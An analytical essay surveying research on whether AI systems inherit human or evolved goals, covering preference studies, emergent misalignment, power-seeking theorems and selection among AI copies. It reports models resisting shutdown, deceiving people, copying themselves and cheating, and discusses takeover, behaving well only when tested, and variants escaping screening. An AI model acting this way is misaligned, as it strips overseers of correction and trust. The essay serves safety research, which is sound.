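Bostrom used the phrase "predictability through inheritance" for the case of a digital copy of a person's brain, which might keep that person's motives. A language model inherits from people much less directly, because pretraining copies patterns in what they wrote rather than the machinery that produces their wants. To continue a ransom note convincingly, a model has to represent what a kidnapper wants, but it doesn't have to want money itself. It also learns from millions of writers and the varied characters they invented, so pretraining produces something more like a cast than a single set of motives. Post-training then makes one member of that cast, the helpful assistant, much more likely to appear. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, described this in a December 2025 talk as conjuring an assistant persona out of the ways a text might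 continue.

Models can probably learn some evolved goals from human writing more easily than others. A model has no stomach, so it can pick up opinions about food but not hunger itself. Wanting approval, resenting unfairness and fearing the end of one's existence depend less on having a body, and people often write about them. These seem the most likely goals for models to inherit, if they inherit any.

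In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith points out that AI developers have an advantage over natural selection. Selection couldn't make early humans want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. During pretraining, a language model learns what people mean by honesty and harmlessness, so post-training can try to make it care about concepts it already has. But a model could understand honesty perfectly without caring about it. So even if models absorb human values along with human knowledge, as Heylighen argues, we still need to find out which of those values guide their behavior.

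### Asking models what they prefer

The simplest way to find out what a language model values is to ask it. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, with the descriptions in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

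They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain a model's choices. On this scale, each outcome has an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, because a model doesn't always answer the same way. The chance that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>) ),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x is one point better on average and both spreads are 1, for example, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better these numbers predict the model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

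Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring apples to pears, pears to plums, and plums to apples, compared with a quarter if a model chose at random between each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option they had rated highest more than 60% of the time.

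The similarity between models is better evidence of how human their values are than consistency alone, since a paperclip maximiser would also be perfectly consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, even across model families. They suggest that the models converge because their pretraining data overlap. Developers also use similar post-training methods, which could have the same effect. Either way, we wouldn't expect this convergence if each model's goals were drawn independently from a vast space.

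Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models tended to discount future money as people do, so that a month's delay matters more if it starts now than if it starts in three years. Larger models were also more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. The researchers tested for something like Hamilton's rule by scoring outcomes in which AIs reproduce, multiplying each new AI's similarity to the model by the reproductive benefit. The models' preferences correlated moderately with these scores, a result the researchers call preliminary. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for leaving copies of itself, so if this preference is real, it probably came from human text or from reasoning about other goals.

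In their best-known result, they calculated from the choices of OpenAI's model GPT-4o that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison with 11 countries and had the model answer on a scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when the scale had no middle option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when the scale included that answer.

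A forced choice can make a very slight preference look like a firm ranking. A shopper who always takes the nearer of two identical tins would seem to value nearness, but wouldn't pay a penny for it. On the other hand, GPT-4o may have simply learned in post-training to give the neutral answer on such a sensitive subject. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny having any preference between nationalities if asked outright. A better test would be to have it divide scarce medicine between two countries when it could easily choose an equal split.

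Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only whether the answer scale began or ended with "strongly agree", and whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, models compared job applicants' cover letters written in different cultural styles, and some results changed considerably when the models were asked for reasons before the rating. They also told models to answer as people from particular countries would. The models' answers differed from the human answers about six times as much as human answers differed between countries, or about twice as much with the best prompts.

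These experiments are good evidence against inferring a model's values from one questionnaire. They don't test whether consistency grows with model size, and Mazeika and colleagues had already reduced one source of instability by asking each question with the options in both orders. A model could rank most outcomes consistently and still give unstable answers about outcomes it values almost equally.

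### Values in real conversations

Anthropic studied the values that its Claude models express in ordinary use. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement and not just facts. Another Claude model then labelled each conversation with the values expressed in the answers. For example, if someone complains that a job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". People who checked a sample found that the labels fitted 98.8% of the time.

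The result was a list of 3,307 values, a few of which were far more common than the rest.

| Value expressed by Claude | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

These are the virtues of a good employee. They aren't on the short list of evolved goals, and people mostly adopt them to keep a job or earn respect. Claude's post-training aimed at much the same qualities directly. They are still familiar human values, though. Huang and colleagues report that all the values in two standard lists, by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, seem to have an equivalent among Claude's. Claude's values differ mainly in emphasis, since more than half of what it expressed was about being useful or about knowing and reasoning well.

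The values Claude expressed also depended heavily on the conversation. "Healthy boundaries" came up when people asked about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events. When a user expressed a value such as authenticity, Claude often expressed it too. It strongly resisted users in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when they asked for something likely to break Anthropic's rules.

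This method is better at finding familiar values than strange ones. A language model chose the labels, and it could label only values that human language can describe. If Claude slightly preferred sentences with a prime number of words, the labeling model would probably have called that preference "clarity". Huang and colleagues define a value by its apparent influence on an answer and make no claim about what Claude wants, just as an employee's politeness to every customer doesn't show whether the employee is kind or only wants to be paid.

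### Failing in the same way every time

A model can fail at a task because it steadily aims at the wrong thing, or because it behaves erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind of failure models show. They gave a model the same task, usually at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias<sup>2</sup> + variance.

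Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance because its average answer is 10. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

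Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming and safety, and found that errors were more incoherent when models had reasoned for longer or taken more steps. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also happened when they compared long and short attempts at the same question, which were about equally successful. In one family of models, the larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend for hard questions was noisy.

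Another experiment trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means that their grasp of the target improved faster than their ability to move towards it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

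However, a model with consistent goals can still make scattered errors, just as a student who badly wants to pass an exam can give a different wrong answer each time she tries the same question. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. Where training rewards the wrong thing, such as flattery, they expect steady error to dominate as models improve.

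They also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence: systems that optimise a fixed goal make up a negligible fraction (measure zero) of all systems that change over time. This has the same weakness as other counting arguments, because developers don't choose systems at random, and they deliberately reward the ability to finish long tasks.

The results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, who asked for one-letter answers to short questions. A model could have quite stable preferences between outcomes and still fail to pursue one of them consistently over hours of work.

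### Changing what a model learns

Some researchers change a model's training and then test whether its values change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't mention them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and it chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. Training on the same code had almost no such effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a computer security class.

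The comparison suggests that the model responded to what the examples implied about the assistant. Joe Carlsmith's interpretation is that the model in effect infers what kind of person would write such code, and then behaves like that person. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this inside the network. They identified a pattern of activity that was unusually strong in the misbehaving models and that, in ordinary text, was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening the pattern produced more bad behaviour, and weakening it produced less.

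The new values were therefore not arbitrary. Training on faulty code could in principle have made a model like odd numbers or hate semicolons, but it produced the values of a recognisable human villain. This may partly be a selection effect, because researchers asked questions that would reveal villainy and could easily have missed a harmless oddity. Still, values drawn at random from the space of possible goals would almost never include enjoying the company of Nazis.

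What people write about AI also seems to influence the models trained on it. Human writing contains many stories in which AIs betray their makers, and a model might take these as descriptions of itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Extra documents about badly behaved AIs made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training shrank these differences but didn't remove them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the effect could differ in the largest systems.

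If this result holds more widely, alien goals become harder to separate from goals found in human writing. The paperclip maximiser, for example, is now a familiar character in human writing. A model that imitated it would have learned from people a goal that no animal ever had.

### Reluctance to be switched off

In some tests, language models have deceived people, tried to copy themselves to other computers or resisted being switched off. Such behavior in an animal would suggest that it wants to survive, but in a language model it has at least three possible explanations, and only one involves an inherited evolved goal.

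A language model that resists shutdown may be imitating human writing. Characters in that writing, including fictional robots, usually don't want to die, so a model that continues the story of an AI facing shutdown may produce resistance. It may instead be reasoning instrumentally, since it can't finish any task once it has been switched off. Or training may have made it persistent. Developers reward models for completing tasks despite errors and missing files, and a model could learn to treat a shutdown command as another obstacle.

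These explanations lead to different predictions. An imitator should resist less if its pretraining text contains many AIs that accept shutdown calmly. A model that reasons instrumentally should stop resisting if another system will certainly finish the job just as well. A model with a habit of persistence should resist in the middle of a task but not after completing it. All three could operate together. A useful means can also turn into a final goal, as happened with the agents that kept collecting keys they didn't need.

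Carlsmith interpreted the evidence in 2025 as showing that models mostly sought power for goals that people can easily recognise, such as being helpful, avoiding harm or completing the task. He allowed that some models may have acquired a drive for survival or power.

### How far the resemblance goes

The case for seeing language models as human-like is that they learned from human writing, so their concepts, and perhaps their motives, should be mostly human. Researchers who look inside models often find patterns that correspond to human concepts, although they are more likely to notice and report patterns they can interpret. Fairly simple post-training also produces assistants that usually behave well in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith thinks this would be surprising if the models were deeply alien.

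The opposing view is that training selects for human-like behaviour on familiar inputs, whatever motives produce it. The CoinRun agent also seemed to be pursuing coins until somebody moved them. Image classifiers similarly do well on ordinary photographs, but can label a carefully altered picture of a gorilla "school bus" when any person would still see a gorilla. Carlsmith also finds some models' private reasoning rather creepy. In one test, a model's reasoning about whether to cheat kept returning to phrases such as "they parted illusions", which have no obvious meaning to a human reader.

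Carlsmith complains that people who worry about AI often learn only from its failures. If a chatbot's bizarre outburst is evidence that its motives are strange, then millions of ordinary conversations must be evidence that they aren't. That is fair, but ordinary conversations are weaker evidence of how a model would behave in extraordinary situations. The experiments with insecure code are more informative here, because they pushed models away from their usual behaviour, and the new behaviour was still of a human kind. But they didn't push the models very far. A model that had new powers, or had rethought its basic concepts, would be in a situation that human writing describes only in fiction.

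A model may also be alien in that it processes language quite unlike a brain, yet still make the same choices as a decent person. Carlsmith argues that safety depends on whether a model's choices ever differ from a decent person's in a catastrophic way.

### Whether alien motives have to be dangerous

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, such an AI's ideal world would be worthless to people, and a superintelligent AI could take over and create it. Carlsmith finds the premise about strange drives plausible but doubts that the conclusion follows.

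Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument assumes an AI that tries to shape the whole future. For such an AI, even a small error in its goals could be disastrous, because it would search for the most extreme way to satisfy them. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions safely. Their safety would depend mainly on a willingness to reject certain actions, such as lying to their developers or resisting shutdown. Similarly, an honest person usually refuses to tell a lie now, even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

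Motives of this kind may still work if they differ somewhat from the human versions. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases, perhaps because schmonesty counts sarcasm as lying. The AI would still refuse to deceive its developers as long as the two concepts agreed about that case. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about some white lies, and we can still trust both to keep accurate accounts.

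Carlsmith compares this with the difference between recognising cats and designing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly inaccurate cat classifier will still label most new photographs correctly. But if it were used to search all possible images for the one it rated most cat-like, the result might be an image that no person would recognise as a cat. He thinks rejecting dangerous actions is more like recognising cats.

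This answer depends on several conditions, which Carlsmith sets out as steps:

1. The AI follows instructions in situations where it has no real opportunity to do serious harm, and its developers can judge accurately whether it does.
2. It isn't behaving well there just to mislead them.
3. Developers understand how its behaviour carries over to new situations well enough to be justifiably confident about the dangerous ones it will actually face.
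4. In those situations, its instructions rule out the harmful actions.

Strange motives mainly threaten the second and third steps. One of them might be a long-term ambition that gives the AI a reason to pretend. Even if the AI doesn't pretend, people will find it harder to predict how an unfamiliar concept applies to a new case. Carlsmith argues that the AI doesn't have to be perfect, because strange behaviour in a dangerous situation may still be harmless. For example, the AI might write nonsense without trying to seize power.

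The comparison with cats is weakest for an AI that pursues a long-term goal. An AI that has to make money over ten years would benefit from finding profitable deceptions that its concept of honesty fails to catch, and the harder it searched, the more it would find. An image classifier has no similar reason to evade its own concept of a cat. Carlsmith accepts that some useful AIs will have long-term goals and that this problem is real. He hopes to limit it by giving the refusals enough weight and by restricting what the AI can do, so that trying to seize power would be difficult and risky. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people solve the problem for later ones.

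He also wants developers to avoid making an AI more intelligent at the moment they give it dangerous opportunities. In his talk he compares doing both at once to getting to know somebody well and then sending them into a high-stakes job on a mind-altering drug. If developers test the AI at the ability level it will have in use, the change from safe to dangerous situations may be much smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

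Carlsmith says that relying on powerful AIs with strange motives is an extremely scary prospect, and he thinks people should try hard to avoid needing to. But human-like motives wouldn't guarantee safety. He points out that a person would be in a very strange situation if, as with an AI, others could retrain them or switch them off at will. A model that had learned from human writing how people respond to such treatment might respond the same way.

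## Whether competition would give AI systems biological goals

An AI system could come to resemble an animal even without learning from human writing. It might protect itself and gather resources because it had worked out that both help with nearly any goal. Competition among AI systems might also favor the ones that survive and spread, as it did among animals. A system that protects itself only because this is useful will stop when it is no longer useful, whereas selection might produce systems that value surviving or copying themselves for its own sake.

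### Useful for nearly everything

Bostrom calls the reasoning route *instrumental convergence*. Some intermediate goals would help achieve many different final goals in many situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had already called such tendencies "basic drives" in 2008, but Bostrom thinks "drive" wrongly suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

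A machine's priorities might also differ from an animal's. A program that can copy itself or move to another computer has little reason to preserve any particular copy, so Bostrom thinks it could put keeping its goal ahead of survival. A sand-counting machine could let itself be deleted if a copy would carry on counting, but it would resist an edit that made it count snowflakes. People, by contrast, often let their values drift, and some decide to have a child even though they expect this to change what they care about.

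*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that agents have an instrumental reason to keep their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about the agent after its goal is edited. But before the edit, the sand-counter still wants sand counted and can predict that the edit would lead to less counting, so preventing the edit looks like an ordinary means to its present goal.

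In 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve, and therefore has no survival instinct to make it dominate others. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) quote this remark in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They prove, without assuming any such instinct, that in many environments most reward functions make it best to keep options open, which often means staying on.

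### Three times in four

Suppose a machine can shut down, which puts it in one end state forever, or stay on, which lets it move to any of three other end states and remain there. The reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to 99 end states, it would be best 99 times in 100.

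The general theorem doesn't need independent rewards. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four end states, and 18 of them put the 3 in a state that the machine can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for any case in which the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another.

They define the power of a position roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the possible reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the machine's power is 1/2 once it has shut down and 3/4 while it is on and can still choose.

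This matters only if the machine gives enough weight to later rewards. Suppose it must pass through a corridor, which has its own random reward, to reach the three end states. If it considers only the next reward, it compares the corridor with shutdown and is equally likely to prefer either.

The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) is about agents that maximise their reward perfectly. Turner and colleagues later updated the paper to point out that such agents can behave very differently from trained ones. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the argument to agents that don't maximise reward perfectly, as long as the process that produces their decisions can easily be redirected towards different goals.

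The result also depends on how many end states we count. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states and staying awake still leads to three, then by the same calculation the machine goes to Dreamland 97 times in 100.

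If this result is right, telling machines about Dreamland would be an easy way to make them harmless. One could reply that a clever machine would see all those states as much the same, but that means giving up the way of counting states that made staying on look attractive. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply. As with the earlier counts of goals, the answer depends on what gets equal weight.

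### Whether being switched off is just another outcome

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a reason to survive that doesn't depend on counting states. He describes a position by the *lotteries* available from it, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. A destroyed agent has only one lottery, the one that results if the world goes on without it. Under slightly idealised assumptions, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others to choose from. Survival is then at least as good as destruction for any goal. Dreamland doesn't change this for an agent that cares only about the outside world, because no dream affects that world.

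Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, would object to treating a machine being off and being on but idle as the same outcome, because the two differ in real life and a machine could care about the difference. Gallow gives every complete description of the world its own random score, independent of the others and equally likely to fall above or below the average. In a one-off choice between any two acts, including a choice between living and dying, the machine is then equally likely to prefer either.

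These arguments seem to conflict because they are about different kinds of goals. A sand-counter cares about being on only because that lets it count, so Tarsney's argument fits it well. An agent with a goal drawn at random from Gallow's space cares about being on or off as much as it cares about anything else, so its survival is hardly ever just a means to something else. Real agents are probably closer to the sand-counter in this respect, since training usually rewards results and ignores most other details.

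Gallow finds that random desires favour some acts over others in more complicated decisions. With three or more options, a machine with random desires is more likely to choose one that leaves little to chance. The expected score of an option that could lead almost anywhere is an average of many random scores, so it is usually in the middle and seldom the highest.

A machine with random desires also tends to keep its choices open. Suppose it is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits on the first day nine times in ten. For similar reasons, it tends to keep its desires unchanged. Suppose changing them would make it choose prize A, while keeping them would let it choose A or B. If the three possible results, A with changed desires and A or B with the original ones, have independent random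 scores from one distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

But keeping choices open can mean risking death. In another of Gallow's examples, a machine can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a machine with random desires is more likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying each time.

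Power has a similar problem. Tarsney proves that we can't always rank positions by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and has an even chance of each of the other two. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. An agent that would be happy with either of two outcomes does better in the first position, where it is certain to get one of them, than in the second, where its chance is 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is 3/5 instead of 1/2.

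Even when power would be useful, it may not be worth pursuing. Gallow says a billion dollars would probably help him, but that he isn't likely to spend his life trying to earn it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy its competitors.

Tarsney expects convergence to predict more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. Tarsney expects it to predict less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and can rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet life. Bostrom also says that competition complicates his thesis, because a latecomer may find the resources already taken. Selection, by contrast, requires several competitors.

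### What selection needs

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. These conditions don't require genes or bodies, so AI systems can meet them. Models differ, copies of a model are identical to the original, and developers often make new models by modifying old ones. People run huge numbers of copies of some models and retire others.

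A small advantage can spread quickly. Suppose 1% of running systems belong to a variant that gains 10% more copies per round than the rest. The ratio of the variant to the others starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each round. The variant reaches half of the population when

1.1<sup>n</sup> = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.2,

which is during the 49th round. With one round per week, this takes less than a year. With one round per human generation of 25 years, it takes about 1,200 years.

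People can stop the variant by screening it out. If they remove a fraction d of its copies each round and leave the others alone, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d), so it falls only if d is greater than 1/11, about 9.1%. For a variant with a copying advantage s, the threshold is s/(1 + s), so people would have to remove more than half of the copies each round if the variant spread twice as fast as the rest.

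Screening that falls just short of the threshold only delays the variant. If people remove 8% of its copies, it still has a net advantage of 1.2% and reaches half of the population in 386 rounds. Wrongly removing ordinary systems also raises the threshold. If a screen removes 5% of them, it must remove about 13.6% of the variant's copies to stop the variant from increasing its share.

Some copies may also escape a screen that catches nearly everything. Suppose one in a thousand of the variant's copies also differs in a way that hides it from the screen, and the screen immediately removes all the others. The hidden copies start at about 1 in 100,000 of the population and keep their 10% advantage, so they reach half of the population in 121 rounds.

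Rice farmers have had this problem with barnyard grass, a common weed. For centuries they pulled it up by hand, which removed the plants that were easiest to recognise and unintentionally selected for those that looked like rice. Some barnyard grass is now hard to tell apart from young rice.

### On the farm and off it

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects competition to weaken human screening. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies and armed forces will hand more and more decisions to AI systems because any that hold back will fall behind their rivals. He expects the AI systems that spread to have selfish traits, meaning that they promote their own spread at the expense of others. They could do this without intending to, as a virus does.

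The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that AI development is more like domestication than evolution in the wild. Lewontin's conditions also hold on a farm, but breeders can look ahead and choose docile animals. Companies that want obedient products could likewise select for obedience, even in a ruthless market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

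Domestication can greatly change how a living thing reproduces. Wild wheat has ears that break apart when ripe and scatter their seeds. Farmers harvested and replanted grain that stayed on the stalk, gradually selecting plants whose ears hold together. Modern wheat covers a large part of the world's farmland but is very bad at sowing itself, an ability it could lose because people did the sowing. Similarly, if customers and developers decide which AI systems to copy, a system doesn't need to want copies of itself to spread.

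But domestication can be reversed. Much of the weedy rice that grows in paddies descends from cultivated rice but has regained the ability to scatter its seeds. An AI system that could rent computers and copy itself would be in a similar position, because a tendency to make copies would directly increase its numbers.

A market can also favour selfish traits while AI systems are still under human control, because buyers select for what they notice and like. They can easily tell whether a system is quick and pleasant, but not whether it hides mistakes that would lose it customers. Selection was simpler in the Novosibirsk experiment, which bred foxes for tameness, because the foxes did not know what the test was for. An AI system might know, and a tendency to behave well only when tested could then spread, much as barnyard grass that resembled rice spread because weeders missed it.

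Even feral systems might not value their own survival as individual animals do. Copies of one model would be like members of a clone, so by Hamilton's rule, selection could favour a copy that sacrificed itself for the others. A worker bee can die when it stings an intruder, and each copy might protect itself just as little. Bostrom suggests that a population of programs that swap memories and skills might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons.

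A desire for mates is even less likely. Engineers sometimes merge two models by averaging their internal numbers, but they choose which models to combine. A desire for status could spread if systems with good reputations were copied more often, though a system could also seek a good reputation only because it helped with other goals.

### Self-perpetuation as the only goal

Jamie Freestone argues in an online essay that self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to be called a goal. On this view, anything else a system does must help it persist, or the system and that behavior will tend to disappear. Freestone thinks Bostrom has the order backwards in treating survival as a means to a final goal, such as managing somebody's schedule.

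Freestone's example is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a signalling substance and glows only when the concentration is high enough to show that many others are nearby. The concentration gets that high inside the squid, where the bacteria get sugar. Their light hides the squid's outline from predators below. The bacteria don't know that they are helping a squid, but glowing helps keep them alive.

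This is a good description of what long selection leaves behind, and Freestone admits that it is close to a tautology. But a thing can also last because something else preserves it, as people maintain a useful hammer that does nothing to protect itself. A system also only needs to last long enough to do what it is going to do. Freestone accepts that an AI could destroy humanity in pursuit of some doomed project and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations.

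Freestone thinks we are safe from rogue AI as long as a system's tasks have no connection with its survival and reproduction. In a market this connection already exists, because developers copy systems that do their tasks well. The connection is fairly harmless if doing the task well is the only way for a system to be copied, but it becomes dangerous if a system can gain more copies by deceiving its users or copying itself.

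### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, argues that an AI which keeps improving itself is unlikely to remain devoted to a goal as simple as making paperclips, because competition would favour agents whose goals serve intelligence itself. The essay still accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality.

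The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land. On his view, selection turns useful means, such as survival and resources, into ends. Intelligence is the most important of these because it improves all the others.

A paperclip maximiser might have a handicap in such a competition. It has to remember what a paperclip is even when its understanding of physics changes completely, and it has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more successful, while its rivals can devote everything to becoming more capable. Over enough rounds, even a small handicap could almost eliminate such agents, as it did the pebble-stacking animals.

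The usual reply is that the maximiser can put off making paperclips and do whatever its rivals do until it has won. The essay's objection is that this doesn't show its motives would survive reflection and unexpected events. That may be true, but an advanced system would need very few resources to store a definition of "paperclip", and it might not need to consult the definition until the competition was over. A pebble-lover who raises a large family to pile up more pebbles avoids being selected against in the same way.

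An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake could also be at a disadvantage, because it might keep improving its mind when it would do better to act. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain. A commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that ants have succeeded by being well suited to their surroundings. Simple programs that copied themselves using few resources and took useful parts from each other might similarly outcompete very intelligent ones. Someone replied that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Selection would therefore favour intelligence only in competitions where it led to more copies.

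The essay also uses humans as evidence. An old urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the early universe, and people also build monasteries and study abstract mathematics. These examples support the idea that intelligent creatures can broaden their goals, but they give much less support to the idea that selection favours broader goals, since monks usually have no children.

The essay lists several results that would count against its view:

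- More capable models keep exactly to their training targets even when their basic concepts change.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect whatever goals they started with.
- Agents that optimise for intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
- Reflection usually leaves narrow goals unchanged, in people or in AI systems.
- One system locks in a simple goal before selection can affect it.

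The contest between broad and narrow agents is the most direct test of the claim about selection, and researchers could run it in simulated worlds. The other tests are mostly about how individual systems change or whether selection gets a chance to act. One commenter agreed with the essay but had trouble making its claim definite enough to bet on.

### If one system wins early

The essay presents the possibility of an early winner as the strongest objection to its argument. A system with a simple goal might gain a decisive advantage and then prevent any rival from developing. Bostrom calls an agent with no serious rivals a *singleton*. According to the essay, however, a singleton would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and control its own descendants, all of which require great intelligence.

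But a singleton could develop that intelligence as a means to its original goal. Selection would act on it only if there were competing variants, and it would have a strong reason to prevent them. It could copy its programs exactly, check the copies for errors and delete any that differed. Lewontin's first condition would then fail, and a goal such as counting sand could last even if a rival with another goal would have spread faster.

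How much selection shapes the goals of AI systems may depend on how long competition lasts. If one system took control after 100 rounds, a variant with a 10% advantage could already have spread widely, but one with a 0.1% advantage would have spread very little.

### Acting like an animal without wanting what animals want

Suppose competition does continue, and all the surviving systems guard their power supplies and make as many copies of themselves as they can. They would behave much like living things, but this wouldn't show that survival was one of their final goals.

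Animals need separate desires partly because they can't work out what will help them reproduce, and the simulated agents with a built-in dislike of thirst had a similar problem. Selection should therefore be most likely to build survival into the goals of simple AI systems. A more capable system could understand why it needed electricity and protect its supply without valuing survival for its own sake.

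Built-in desires might still have advantages. Working out the value of survival takes time, and a system could get the answer wrong, while an aversion to being switched off would work immediately. Training could also make survival an end in itself, as it made collecting keys an end in itself for the key-collecting agents.

We might learn more about such a system's final goals from how it used its resources once it was secure. If it wanted copies of itself for their own sake, it would keep making them. A system that wanted to count sand might have fought just as hard for the same power stations, but it would then use them for counting.
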